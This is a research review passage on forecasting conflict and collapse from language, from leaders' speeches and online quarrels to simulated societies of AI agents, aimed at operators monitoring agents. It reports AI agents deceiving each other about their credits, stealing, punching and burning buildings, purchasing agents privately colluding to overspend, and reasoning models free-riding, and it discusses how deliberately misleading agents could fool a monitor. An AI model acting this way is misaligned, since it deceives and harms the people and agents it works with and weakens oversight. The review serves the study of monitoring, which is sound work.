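Trained scorers rate two or three paragraphs a minute, which is far too slow to keep up with a busy group of agents. Suedfeld tested a program that counts words such as "possibly" and "absolutely". Its scores correlated at only 0.13 with human scores for integrative complexity, and at almost zero for the more complex passages. Winter also struggled to get computers to recognise power imagery, which depends on themes rather than particular words. Both tried this before today's language models, which can probably score themes much better.

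Later software allowed a far larger test. Morrison (2023), in *The integrative complexity of the heads of government*, used a program called AutoIC to score 1.3 million paragraphs by American, British and Soviet or Russian leaders. Morrison took all 175 crises involving these countries between 1918 and 2019 from an existing database, so the crises were not chosen by how they ended, and had enough text for 142 of them.

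Complexity was lower in the two months before a crisis began (p = 0.01), but the effect was modest. If the analysis was an ordinary logistic regression, its coefficient of −1.07 means that a fall of half a point in complexity would raise a 10 percent chance of a crisis to about 16 percent. Half a point is a large change, since the average scores for whole crises ranged only from 1.29 to 2.58.

Complexity was less useful for predicting what happened once a crisis had started. Countries whose leaders wrote more simply responded more forcefully, but this link was no longer significant after Morrison controlled for how the crisis began and how serious the threat was. In the Berlin crisis of 1958, American statements were among the simplest in the data and Soviet statements among the most complex, and no war followed.

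Morrison's dissertation, *The relationship between political leaders' integrative complexity and the use of violence* (2024), reports that lower complexity went with heavier reliance on violence and more deaths. It found no statistically significant link between complexity and who started the violence. The measure therefore seems better at indicating how bad a conflict will be than whether it will turn violent, though the operator most wants to know the latter.

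### Phrases meant as warnings

Governments intend some official phrases as warnings. *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller, 2013) describes how China has issued a graded series of protests, press commentaries and leaders' statements before using force, including in Korea in 1950, against India in 1962 and against Vietnam in 1979. In early October 1950, Premier Zhou Enlai told the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if American troops crossed the 38th parallel into North Korea. American officials suspected a bluff, but Chinese troops attacked later that month.

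Such phrases are easy to search for, and a reader who knows the series can tell how serious a dispute has become. But China has used similar warnings in confrontations where it did not then use force. This is partly because a threat is meant to make the other side back down. When a threat succeeds, no attack follows, and anyone scoring the phrase as a forecast will count a false alarm.

An operator could create such a series by requiring agents to post a standard notice before they escalate a dispute. This could help with open quarrels, but not with quiet rule-breaking.

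### Public words, private words and actions

Zhou gave his warning in private, through a diplomat. Many theorists give more weight to public threats, because a leader who publicly backs down suffers for it, while private threats seem to carry no such penalty. Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, tested this on more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958–63. They found that material actions shaped policymakers' perceptions more than either kind of statement did, and that private statements communicated more precisely than public ones.

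The study measured what policymakers believed, so it cannot show which signals best predicted what the other side would do. Policymakers receive far more information than they can use, and an action may be easier to notice than a sentence in a speech. An operator whose software reads everything has less need to rely on the signals that are easiest to notice.

The result suggests treating direct messages between two agents separately from posts on the shared board, though it is less clear that the direct messages will be more honest. Suedfeld and colleagues list five studies that compared the complexity of leaders' public and private texts before conflicts or in similar situations, and only two found the difference expected if leaders were managing their public image. The private messages in Berlin were also messages a government wanted its opponent to read. By contrast, when two purchasing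 agents privately agree to overspend, they mean the message to stay between them, so an operator who reads it is closer to intercepting a plan than to receiving a warning.

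## Conversations and online communities: small conflicts in large numbers

Researchers who study leaders' speeches have at most a few hundred crises to work with. The talk pages of English Wikipedia, where editors discuss changes to articles, contain roughly 50 million conversations. Only a small share turn nasty, but that is enough to train a model on some quarrels and test it on others.

### Pairs of civil conversations

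Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Conversations Gone Awry*, asked whether the first two comments of an initially civil conversation predict a later personal attack by one of the two writers. Researchers call this turn from civility to attack "derailment".

To find examples, the researchers used a program that scores comments for toxicity, and three crowdworkers read each conversation it picked out. The researchers kept the 14 percent that all three judged to end in a personal attack, and dropped any that had been rude earlier. They then paired each one with a conversation from the same talk page that stayed civil, which gave 1,270 conversations in 635 pairs. Politics and religion attract more attacks than other topics, so without the pairing a model could predict attacks well from the topic alone, much as a war model can predict well from the country alone.

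Conversations that later derailed were more likely to open with a direct question or a sentence beginning with "you", while those that stayed civil were more likely to open with a greeting, thanks or a hedge such as "it seems". In the first reply, sentences beginning with "you" were again linked to later attacks, and sentences beginning with "I" or "we" to continued civility. If these patterns held for AI agents, a purchasing agent's message "Why did you order these parts?" would be a worse sign than "It seems this order is over the limit."

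The researchers also sorted comments into six types, such as offers to coordinate work and disputes about facts, based on the replies they tend to get. The table shows how often each kind of information led to the right choice between two conversations, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Information from the first two comments | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Individual words | 56.7% |
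| Comment types | 59.2% |
| Politeness and directness | 60.5% |
| Politeness, directness and comment types | 61.6% |
| Toxicity scores | 60.5% |
| All of these except individual words | 64.9% |
| Human readers | 72.0% |

Each choice is between two conversations on the same page, so 61.6 percent accuracy corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.62 for such conversations. The human figure is the majority vote of three volunteers on only 100 pairs, so their true accuracy could be from about 62 to 80 percent.

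The cues also predicted attacks that came later than the next comment. In the 282 pairs where the attack came after the fourth comment, predictions based on politeness, directness and comment types were right 67.4 percent of the time. The cues came from both people. When the future attacker opened the conversation, the other person's reply also contained more "you" than usual. An operator should therefore score the exchange between two agents, and not assume that the agent with the sharper tone will break the rules.

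### A forecast after every comment

A model that makes one forecast after two comments cannot use the comments that follow. A moderator needs an updated forecast after each comment, without knowing when the conversation will end. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019), in *Trouble on the Horizon*, built a neural network called CRAFT for this purpose. They first trained it to predict the next comment in a million unlabelled Wikipedia conversations, then trained it on a few thousand labelled ones to estimate the risk of an attack. The first estimate above a threshold counts as a warning for the whole conversation.

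The researchers enlarged the Wikipedia collection to 4,188 conversations and added 6,842 from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. On Reddit, CRAFT had to forecast whether a moderator would remove a comment for rudeness or hostility. It was right about 66.5 percent of the Wikipedia conversations and 63.4 percent of the Reddit ones. It forecast 77 percent of the derailments in both collections, but also gave warnings in 44 percent of the civil Wikipedia conversations and 51 percent of the civil Reddit ones.

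On Wikipedia, the first warning came an average of three comments before the attack. It came at least three hours ahead in over half of the correctly forecast cases, and at least twelve hours ahead in 39 percent. Most of that time was spent waiting for people to reply, so three messages between agents would take much less time.

The warning rule helps explain the many false alarms, since each new comment is another chance for the estimate to cross the threshold. *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (Yuan, De Kock and Leckie, 2026) instead averages the estimates over a conversation, so a single spike is less likely to flag it. This average is useful for comparing models, but a live monitor can only average the estimates made so far.

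### Language models and tension that fades

Later researchers replaced CRAFT with language models already trained on large amounts of general text. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2021), in *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment*, found that such a model did better than earlier ones. They also tried training it on unfinished conversations so that it would warn earlier. With good data, this worked but slightly reduced accuracy. With noisy data, it seriously harmed the model's performance.

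Earlier papers had tested their models in incompatible ways, so *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models on the same 19,578 Reddit conversations, half of which had derailed. The best, Google's Gemma2 9B, reached 71.0 percent accuracy, against 62.8 percent for CRAFT. The improvement came entirely from fewer false alarms. Gemma2 wrongly flagged 34.2 percent of civil conversations, against 55.5 percent for CRAFT, but it caught 76 percent of derailments, against CRAFT's 81 percent. On Wikipedia conversations, Gemma2's accuracy was 69.2 percent. Gemma2 9B is a small model from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence of what the largest current models could do.

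Tran and colleagues also tested Gemma2 with just the latest comment, and its accuracy fell only to 68.7 percent. Most of its success therefore seems to come from recognizing tension in that comment, which is closer to detection than to forecasting. The earlier comments mattered more for withdrawing warnings. With the whole conversation, Gemma2 withdrew a warning correctly in 8.4 percent of all conversations and wrongly in 6.6 percent. With only the latest comment, it withdrew more warnings wrongly (14.7 percent) than correctly (10.0 percent).

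Training may partly explain the models' false alerts. The models learn from conversations cut off just before the last comment, so they rarely see a heated moment labelled as one that passed. *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026) tests whether people handle such moments better. Nine volunteers read Reddit conversations one comment at a time, and after each comment either raised an alert or asked to see the next. In their second round, they were about as accurate overall as Gemma2, but raised false alerts in only 15.6 percent of civil conversations, compared with 36.2 percent for the model on the same sample. The human figure is imprecise because it is based on only 45 readings, 7 of which produced false alerts. The volunteers also caught only 56 percent of the derailments.

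On average, the volunteers raised alerts at moments that Gemma2 rated as less tense than those at which it raised its own, so they were not simply waiting for worse language. But they timed their alerts better. Gemma2's estimate of tension fell immediately after only 24 percent of the volunteers' alerts, compared with 61 percent of its own.

Kim and colleagues tried to copy this skill. When Gemma2's estimate crosses the threshold, a second language model writes ten possible next comments, and Gemma2 estimates the risk after each. If at least eight look calm, the system holds back the alert and waits for the real comment. In one thread about the actor Leonardo DiCaprio's relationships, someone asked whether the previous commenter thought people should not be allowed to call DiCaprio creepy. The question looked hostile, but nine of the ten simulated replies were calm, and the thread stayed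 civil.

This method cut false alarms from 34.3 to 26.7 percent with no loss of accuracy, though the share of derailments caught fell from 76.1 to 68.4 percent. Gemma2 alone did almost as well with a higher threshold for warnings, catching 66.8 percent at the same false-alarm rate, although the researchers used the test results to choose that threshold. The simulated replies therefore added less than two percentage points to the share caught, and most of the reduction in false alarms came from giving fewer warnings. The higher threshold worked better on the Wikipedia data, from which the researchers had removed conversations with early rudeness.

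*Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) had already used simulated continuations to forecast derailment, and reported better results than earlier methods. But Kim and colleagues point out that the system in that paper makes its forecast just before the final comment, and nobody watching a live conversation knows which comment will be the last.

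All these models learned from hundreds or thousands of labelled quarrels. A site without that many could borrow a model from elsewhere, but this is risky because words that signal trouble in a political debate may not do so in a software project. Yuan and colleagues tried to make their models less dependent on vocabulary by teaching them what each comment does, such as complaining, thanking or criticising. A sarcastic "you're right", for example, counts as disagreement. This helped most when the models had few examples or were trained on one site and used on another, among Wikipedia, Reddit and GitHub, where programmers work on shared code. *Toxicity Ahead* (2025) takes a related approach to GitHub conversations, using a language model to summarise how a conversation is developing and then make a forecast from the summary. Either method might fail on debates among AI agents, which may stay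 polite even when they go wrong.

### What balanced test sets hide

Half of the conversations in the Wikipedia and Reddit test sets derail, but derailment is much rarer in ordinary traffic. About 1 percent of Wikipedia comments are antisocial, according to an estimate quoted in the 2018 paper by Zhang and colleagues. That figure is for comments rather than derailed conversations, but it is reasonable for an illustration, and the table applies it to the Reddit results.

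| Forecaster | Derailments caught | False alarms among civil conversations | Precision in the test | Precision if 1% derail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 81.1% | 55.5% | 59.4% | 1.5% |
| Gemma2 | 76.1% | 34.3% | 69.1% | 2.2% |
| Gemma2 with simulated replies | 68.4% | 26.7% | 72.1% | 2.5% |
| Human volunteers, second round | 55.6% | 15.6% | 75.9% | 3.5% |

Even the volunteers' warnings would be wrong about 96 times out of 100. For half of its warnings to be right, the system with simulated replies would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.7 percent, and its current rate is nearly forty times higher. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil acknowledge the problem and say that a real system would need a stricter threshold, which would make it miss more attacks.

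The last column is probably too pessimistic, though. The researchers took each civil conversation from the same page or post as one that derailed, so the civil half of the test contains many heated topics. Ordinary traffic includes many dull exchanges about spelling and formatting, which should set off fewer false alarms, but a paired test can't measure how many fewer. The GitHub collection that Yuan and colleagues used, with 696 civil conversations and 202 that derailed, is closer to real conditions, but its derailment rate is still 22 percent.

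### Showing the warning to the people involved

A warning that is usually wrong may still be useful if it only makes someone reread a draft. *Thread With Caution* (Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2022) tested this with ConvoWizard, a browser extension for ChangeMyView based on CRAFT. It told users when a conversation was at risk and how their draft reply might affect that risk. After participants had used the tool freely for a month, a two-month experiment compared the same people with and without its warnings.

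When the tool warned them, participants spent 9 percent longer on their replies. Their edits tended to lower the estimated risk, whereas edits made without the warning tended to raise it. The effects were small, and a calmer draft does not prove that anyone avoided a fight. Most participants found the tool helpful, but 62 percent of users said false alarms were common, according to Kim and colleagues.

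Purchasing agents could easily receive such warnings too, though they might only learn to avoid the wording that triggers the warnings. The operator would also find it harder to measure precision, because a conversation that calms down after a warning looks the same in the records as a false alarm. To address this, the operator could withhold some warnings at random and compare the outcomes, an approach suggested by the experiment with ConvoWizard.

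A different risk is that moderators who receive a warning might shut down a conversation or blame its participants for something that has not happened. *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions* (2022) discusses this risk and describes a forecasting tool for moderators.

### Betrayal between allies

Most derailments are probably unplanned, so the writers have little reason to hide what is coming. In the board game Diplomacy, a player who plans to betray an ally has a strong reason to hide it. Seven players, each in charge of a European power, negotiate mostly in private messages and then submit their moves at the same time. A player usually needs an ally's support to win a battle, and can promise an ally support while preparing to attack them.

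Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, studied 249 online games with 145,000 messages. They used only the players' moves to identify friendships, in which two players repeatedly supported each other, and betrayals, in which one friend turned to attacking the other. The researchers matched each friendship that ended in betrayal with a lasting one of similar length at a similar stage of the game. They analyzed only messages sent before the final friendly move, while the victim still trusted the betrayer.

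In lasting friendships, both players wrote in much the same way. Before a betrayal, the future betrayer was more positive than the victim and used fewer planning words such as "next" and "thereafter". The betrayer was also slightly more polite, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). In one game, Austria called Germany's proposal "a perfect plan" and thanked its ally, then immediately invaded German territory.

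Thanks and greetings predicted civility on Wikipedia, but in the game Diplomacy an unusually friendly ally was more likely to attack. A monitor that treats politeness as reassuring would therefore do worst with agents that are deliberately misleading one another. Diplomacy players who betrayed an ally became less polite as the betrayal approached, while their victims became more polite, so a change in an agent's tone may be more informative than the tone itself.

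The signal was weak. A model using these cues correctly classified 57 percent of game seasons as belonging to a doomed or a lasting friendship, while always answering "lasting" would have been right 52 percent of the time. Niculae and colleagues then looked only at friendships that ended in betrayal and tried to identify the last season before the break. These final seasons made up 14 percent of the total. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.31, compared with about 0.25 for flagging every season.

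The paper reports that the model did better than the players, who failed to see the betrayals coming. The way the cases were selected guarantees this, because a player who suspected an ally would have stopped helping or attacked first, and the case would not have entered the data. A more modest finding matters for agents: people who were trying to hide a plan still revealed a little of it, which the simplest theory of cheap talk would not predict.

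### Raids between communities

*Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web* (Kumar, Hamilton and colleagues, 2018) examines conflict between communities, which is closer to the breakdown of a group than quarrels and betrayals between two people are. The study covers 36,000 Reddit communities over 40 months. It looked for cases where a post in one community linked to a discussion in another and members of the first followed the link to join in. In one example, a post in a forum about conspiracy theories called the members of a documentaries forum "brainwashed idiots", and several readers went there to leave angry comments.

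The researchers found 137,113 links between communities. They counted 22,075 of these as mobilisations because comments in the linked discussion by members of the linking community grew more than usual. A program classified 1,809 of the mobilisations as hostile, based on the tone of the linking post. The program's labels matched those of human readers on 80 percent of posts, so that count is approximate.

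Fewer than 1 percent of the communities that posted links started 74 percent of the raids. Very active members usually wrote the post that set off a raid, but the people who carried it out were less active than average in their own community. *Extracting Inter-community Conflicts in Reddit* (2018) maps conflicts between communities by looking for groups of people who behave well in one community and badly in another.

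Kumar and colleagues then tried to predict, as soon as a link appeared, whether it would mobilise people. The table shows the AUROC for each kind of model.

| Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Text of the post | 0.66 |
| 263 hand-picked measures of the post, its author and the communities | 0.67 |
| Text, plus where the author and others usually post | 0.72 |
| All of the above | 0.76 |

Information about who was writing, and to which community, clearly improved predictions over the text alone. For the purchasing agents, the equivalent would be a record of which agents have previously persuaded others to act. Because so few communities start most raids, the model should also have to outperform a simple rule that flags every hostile link from a community with a history of raiding.

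The model predicts any mobilisation, friendly or hostile, and about 92 percent of mobilisations were not hostile. Hostile raids followed only 1.3 percent of links. If the model detected raids with the same AUROC of 0.76, and its scores for raids and for other links followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught half the raids would still give about 24 false warnings for each correct one.

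In the month after the raids, attackers became more active in the community they had raided, and the members who had responded to them became less active there. In some communities, though, the defenders remained active, and these defenders had replied to the attackers more often and used more angry words than the attackers did. The researchers did not test whether the angry replies helped, and members of a more committed community may simply argue harder. But a monitor that uses anger as a sign of collapse would have flagged the communities where defenders remained active.

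## Experiments with societies of AI agents

In simulated societies of AI agents, the link between hostility and collapse looks even weaker than in the Reddit raids. In one 2026 experiment, two groups died out. One spent its few days fighting, while the other committed only two offences.

Researchers can rerun these societies as often as they like. So far they have mostly used them to see which survive, and have seldom checked whether the agents' messages gave any warning of collapse.

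### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which agents must share a resource without using it up. In its best-known version, five copies of one model fish the same lake. Each month, every agent decides how much to catch, and then the agents discuss what to do next. The remaining fish double by the following month, up to 100.

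From a full lake, the five agents can take 50 fish a month, or 10 each, indefinitely. If each takes 12 instead, they leave 40 fish, which become 80. The next month they leave 20, which become 40, and in the third month they empty the lake. By then they have had only two discussions in which to notice and correct the mistake, whereas the fish count shows the problem after the first month.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues summarise the results as 43 collapses among 45 combinations of model and scenario. Only the largest models ever kept the resource going, and the best of them did so in fewer than 54 percent of runs. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the failure rate is weak evidence about current ones.

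Piatti and colleagues also found that communication was key to success. This doesn't show whether agents' messages can predict how a group will fare, because groups may need discussion to succeed and still send much the same messages before a collapse as before a good year.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) mentions one possible reason for the collapses: agents cannot foresee the long-term effects of their catches. It describes a remedy, which is to add a sentence to each agent's instructions saying that the stock will shrink if everyone takes more than a stated amount. If this explanation is right, agents without that sentence could not warn one another, because none of them would know that the fish were running out, and their messages might even sound calm.

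Later experiments changed the institutions around the agents. According to Hyland-Wood and colleagues, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained to reason at length often avoided joining an institution that punished free-riders, and free-rode themselves, while some models without that training joined and cooperated. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that contracts and mediators sustained far more cooperation than reputation or repeated play did. An operator knows which model the agents run on and whether a contract binds them before the agents write anything, so a forecast that uses their messages has to be more accurate than one based on those facts alone.

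### Laws that agents propose and then reject

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) lets the fishing agents govern themselves. Each agent needs seven fish a round and drops out for good if its savings cannot cover a shortfall. The agents can propose laws, written as short programs. Software tests each law and shows the voters a preview of its effects, and the law comes into force if a majority votes for it.

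Rehm used eight models and three lakes. The first lake could always hold 100 fish. The second shrank until it could barely feed five agents, and the third shrank until it could not feed all five. In the first lake, 52.5 percent of groups without laws lasted all 12 rounds with nobody starving, compared with 75 percent of groups with laws. The difference is not statistically significant after Rehm's correction for running six such tests. In the shrinking lakes, hardly any groups lasted all 12 rounds without starvation, whether or not they had laws.

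A forecaster who predicted that self-governing groups with the first lake would survive and those with the other two would fail would have been right about 107 of the 120 groups, or 89 percent, without reading any of their messages.

The agents' proposals would have been a poor guide in any case. The table shows the kinds of laws they proposed across the three lakes and how often each kind passed.

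| Kind of law | Share of all proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare payments | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removing a member, preview names the victim | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removing a member, preview shows nobody leaving | 4.5% | 7.1% |

In the smallest lake, the catch cannot feed all five members, so removing one is among the few measures that can prevent starvation. Agents proposed it often, but when the preview named the victim, only about 6 of some 370 such laws passed. These votes suggested that the group would not recover, whereas someone reading only the proposals, which are equally public, might expect it to because its members were working on a remedy.

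To find out why, Rehm put the same removal law to voters repeatedly and changed only the details. They approved it 8 percent of the time when the preview named the agent who would be removed immediately, and 55 percent of the time when the removal would come in a later crisis. Showing voters the full program did not close the gap, even though most of them understood it well enough to describe the removal in their own words.

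Either of two changes raised survival in the smallest lake from 2.5 to 27.5 percent. When the models could reason at length, they proposed more removals and passed more of them. When the group had a stock of savings, removal proposals almost disappeared, and most of the successful groups shared out the savings instead. A monitor that counted harsh proposals would have rated the groups that reasoned at length as much more at risk than the groups with savings, even though both survived equally often.

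### Stating the better choice without making it

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports a simpler gap between what agents say and what they do. Six agents start with 40 units each and play ten rounds, putting 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool each round. If the pool ends below 120 units, a disaster destroys everyone's savings with probability *p*.

An agent that puts in 2 every round keeps 20 units if the group reaches its target. An agent in a group where nobody contributes keeps 40(1 − *p*) on average, which is 36 units when the risk *p* is 10 percent and 4 units when it is 90 percent. In separate calls that did not affect the game, the researchers asked the agents which of these two strategies paid better. Several models answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed, but their contributions stayed about the same.

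GPT-5.6 Luna adjusted how much it contributed according to the risk once its instructions said that only its own payoff mattered, so the gap between what agents say is sensible and what they do is not universal. But operators should not assume that agents will act on their own advice.

The agents in this game do not send each other messages. Even if they did, some failures would leave no time for a warning. Six agents that each contribute only their share reach 120 with nothing to spare, so a single agent that stops in the last round can make the group fail. This often happened in groups that mixed two models.

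### Five towns, fifteen days

The simulated town built by Akkil and colleagues gave agents far more to do and talk about. It has more than 40 places, live New York weather and news, and over 120 tools for moving, talking, voting, publishing and trading. Its ten residents have fixed roles, such as scientist, resource strategist or conflict mediator.

Each agent has an energy level that falls constantly, and the agent dies if it reaches zero. Recharging costs a credit. Agents start with three credits and can earn more by presenting recent work to the others, who vote on which agents deserve a grant. They can also give credits away or steal them. A separate influence score rises when an agent gets a proposal passed, publishes a good article, or hugs, kisses or punches another agent.

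The rules forbid theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, and the agents' instructions call physical violence criminal. The town has a short constitution, which the residents can amend if 70 percent of them agree. They can also vote to remove a member. Nobody enforces the rules. A police station accepts complaints, but Hyland-Wood and colleagues found that a complaint had no effect.

Akkil and colleagues ran five such towns for up to 15 days. Four towns each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four. The table combines figures from their paper and their post about the experiment.

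| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Votes | Public posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 249 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | Moderate number, 55–85% in favour | 281 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Most of any town, close to an even split | 360 |
| Grok | 0, within about 4 days | 183 | Few proposals | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 | None | 12 |

The crime counts are approximate. For the mixed town, the paper attributes 237 offences to individual agents, not 352.

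The table gives little support for the idea that crime led to extinction in these towns. The most violent town kept all ten residents, and one of the two most peaceful lost all of them. News coverage drew the most attention to the Grok town. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) puts that town's crimes and extinction side by side in its headline, as if one had led to the other.

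Hyland-Wood and colleagues studied the released logs to rebuild the town and concluded that the deaths came from lack of energy, not crime. Some agents died with credits they could have spent on recharging. Although the group failed as a whole, deaths like these fit none of the four kinds of breakdown neatly, because each agent ran down its own supply.

In the rebuilt town, too, more crime did not go with more deaths. The researchers ran it three times on a newer Grok model with no rules enforced. The run with 33 crimes ended with seven agents alive. The other two runs had four crimes in total and ended with two and three agents alive.

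### What the residents wrote beforehand

Akkil and colleagues publish excerpts from the Grok town that cover 90 minutes of the first day. An agent called Blackbox punched another, Anchor, saying "Pay for that", and Anchor hit back within the same minute. About an hour later, Flora threatened Anchor over unpaid contributions, then stole Anchor's credits five minutes later. In these excerpts, threats and insults mostly came at the same time as the attacks. The longest warning came five minutes ahead and was of a single theft, about three days before the town died out.

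The paper quotes no messages from the GPT-5-mini town, but it reports that the agents made only 12 public posts and declared almost no relationships with one another. Some brought proposals to the town hall, but nobody voted on them. Any warning would have had to come from this inactivity, since there was no anger to detect.

The two towns that died out were also the two that posted least, but this is weak evidence that low activity warns of collapse. As with the two wars among five diplomatic crises, chance alone would produce such a match one time in ten. Dead agents also stop posting, so a count for the whole run partly reflects the deaths it is supposed to predict. The mixed town lost seven residents even though it posted more than any other. Counting only the posts from the first day or two would test the idea properly.

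Direct calls for help are hard to interpret. In the Claude town, where no agents died, Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases of agents falsely claiming to have run out of credits. The same thing happened in the Grok town, where an agent called Mira told others that it was dying and needed one credit. Mira had about 15 credits and never recharged. The researchers count this as deception, and Mira did mislead others about its credits. But every agent in that town soon died, so its claim to be dying may well have been true. A monitor that checked only the credit records would have dismissed the message.

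The clearest sequence of words and actions comes from the mixed town. Flora, which ran on Gemini there, began burning buildings on day 4. On day 10, Kade, an agent running on Claude whose home Flora had burned down twice, sent Flora a threat listing the fires, then stole from Flora twice. Kade had committed no offences in the Claude town. The threat came before the thefts, but Flora's fires had been in the action log for six days by then.

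Another agent in the mixed town, Mira, cast the deciding vote for its own removal. Akkil and colleagues quote its diary, where Mira called the vote "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". They do not say whether Mira wrote this before or after the vote. The diary is also not public text, because other agents cannot read it.

Approval rates in votes were also a misleading indicator of a town's health, at least on the scale the team had set. The team treated 55 to 85 percent approval as healthy and anything higher as a sign that residents were approving proposals without real debate. By that standard, the Gemini town was healthy even though it had 683 crimes, and the Claude town, which had no crimes, was not healthy.

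### Would the first week have been enough?

Akkil and colleagues argue that the towns' crime curves had separated within the first week and that the outcomes were essentially fixed by then. They conclude that early warning looks like "a tractable target". This is the most direct statement anyone has made about forecasting how an agent society will turn out.

The day-7 forecast uses crime counts, which come from the action log, not the agents' messages. Two of the five towns had already died out by the end of the first week, so for them the forecast would have come after the event. Crime counts also did not distinguish the towns that survived from those that died out. The Claude and GPT-5-mini towns both had counts close to zero, but the Claude town ended with ten residents and the GPT-5-mini town with none.

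The outcomes need firmer definitions. The team assigned labels such as "collapse" or "dysfunction" after the runs, using a written guide that defines collapse as the loss of more than half of the agents. By that definition, the GPT-5-mini and mixed towns also collapsed, but the team gave them other labels. The guide also describes dysfunction as leaving the population intact, although every GPT-5-mini agent died.

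The team's reading of the mixed town, where crime rose quickly and then levelled off, has similar problems. The paper suggests that the residents may have developed some restraint. But the post mentions that crime levelled off when seven of the ten agents died, and those deaths are a simpler explanation.

The post also concludes that agent societies reach tipping points and collapse all at once, so monitoring them and then intervening may be too slow. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's optimism. Five towns are too few to show which view is right, and neither view fits the Gemini town very well, because crimes there accumulated at a nearly steady rate for 15 days.

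A bigger difficulty is that the model's name alone may predict the outcome. Akkil and colleagues say they ran each town several times and got the same overall result each time, although they report figures from only one run of each. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe the experiment as one run per model. If the results were that consistent, an operator could have forecast the GPT-5-mini town's death before the first message, using the result of the previous run.

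Other evidence supports using the model's name as a baseline forecast. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) had 625 agents at a time play a repeated game in which each could cooperate with its neighbours or exploit them. The agents exchanged no messages, but levels of cooperation differed markedly across nine models under identical rules. Modified versions of a model also differed from the original, so the baseline has to specify the exact version.

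An agent's instructions can be as revealing as its messages. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' rebuilt town, an agent named Anchor was behind most of the crime. Its role description tells it to "manufacture productive conflict" and suggests physical confrontations as a way to do it, so a reader could have guessed without seeing its messages that Anchor would start trouble.

Neither baseline is perfect. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 percent of their actions in their own town but in only 0.4 percent in the mixed one. In the mixed town, Anchor, which ran on Gemini, committed 3 of the 237 offences, while Flora and Mira committed 216. The other agents in a town evidently affect how an agent behaves, and messages may help capture that effect.

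### A test the logs would allow

Akkil and colleagues have released their prompts and the logs of the five towns. A forecasting test would start with a dated event, such as an agent's death. At the end of each day, one model would use each agent's energy, credits and last recharge time to estimate its chance of dying the next day. A second model would get the same records plus the messages. The second should do better if the messages contain a warning that the records lack.

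The logs include 27 deaths, but these come from only three towns. This creates a problem similar to that of country constants in war forecasting. A program that reads the messages could score well just by recognising GPT-5-mini's style, because agents that write that way tend to die, without detecting anything about their situation. The test would have to measure how well the program predicts which agents die, and when, within a town. Even in the mixed town, style could reveal who survives, since both agents running on Claude seem to have been among its three survivors.

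Researchers need many runs of the same model with different endings to forecast what will happen to a whole town. Hyland-Wood and colleagues have published 95 runs of their rebuilt town, all using Grok. In their first study, 8 of 21 runs ended with fewer than five agents alive. The choice of model cannot explain why the runs ended differently, but the runs did vary in which crimes the software blocked.

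Even this sample is small. With 8 collapses and 13 survivals, a score with no predictive value would get an AUROC between about 0.24 and 0.76 in 95 percent of tests, so a result of 0.75 would be indistinguishable from guessing. The rebuilt town also runs for only two or three simulated days, with energy draining in six simulated hours, which leaves little time for early warning.

Nobody appears to have published a forecasting test on either set of logs. Hyland-Wood and colleagues used the original logs to reconstruct the town's rules, and their own studies are about preventing and punishing crime.

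### Ten agents are not a thousand

These societies are all small, and a warning sign that works for ten agents may not work for a larger group. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of group size in a much simpler setting. In each encounter, two agents drawn at random each choose one of two words. They gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't, and each agent remembers its last five encounters. Nothing rewards agreement across the whole group, but most groups end up using a single word.

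Running a language model for thousands of agents would cost too much, so the researchers recorded each model's probability of choosing each word for every possible memory. Simulated agents then chose words by sampling from these stored probabilities. The researchers checked that the simulated agents behaved like real language-model agents.

A single agent's preference often predicted the group's choice poorly. For the words "her" and "his", individual agents on all four models had almost identical tendencies, yet Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his". In one case, the effect of interaction depended on group size. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", and groups reversed that preference only when they had at least six members, so a test with five agents would not have revealed the reversal.

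Larger groups were also more predictable. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. That size was 2 agents for one combination of model and words and around 10,000 for another. A few large Llama groups never agreed.

In small groups, early chance events largely decide the outcome, so the first messages could help to forecast it. In a large group of identical agents, the outcome of the previous run at the same size may already be a very good forecast, so messages would add less. But an operator cannot tell from a small trial which of these situations applies, and an open forum such as Moltbook has many agents, which are not identical.

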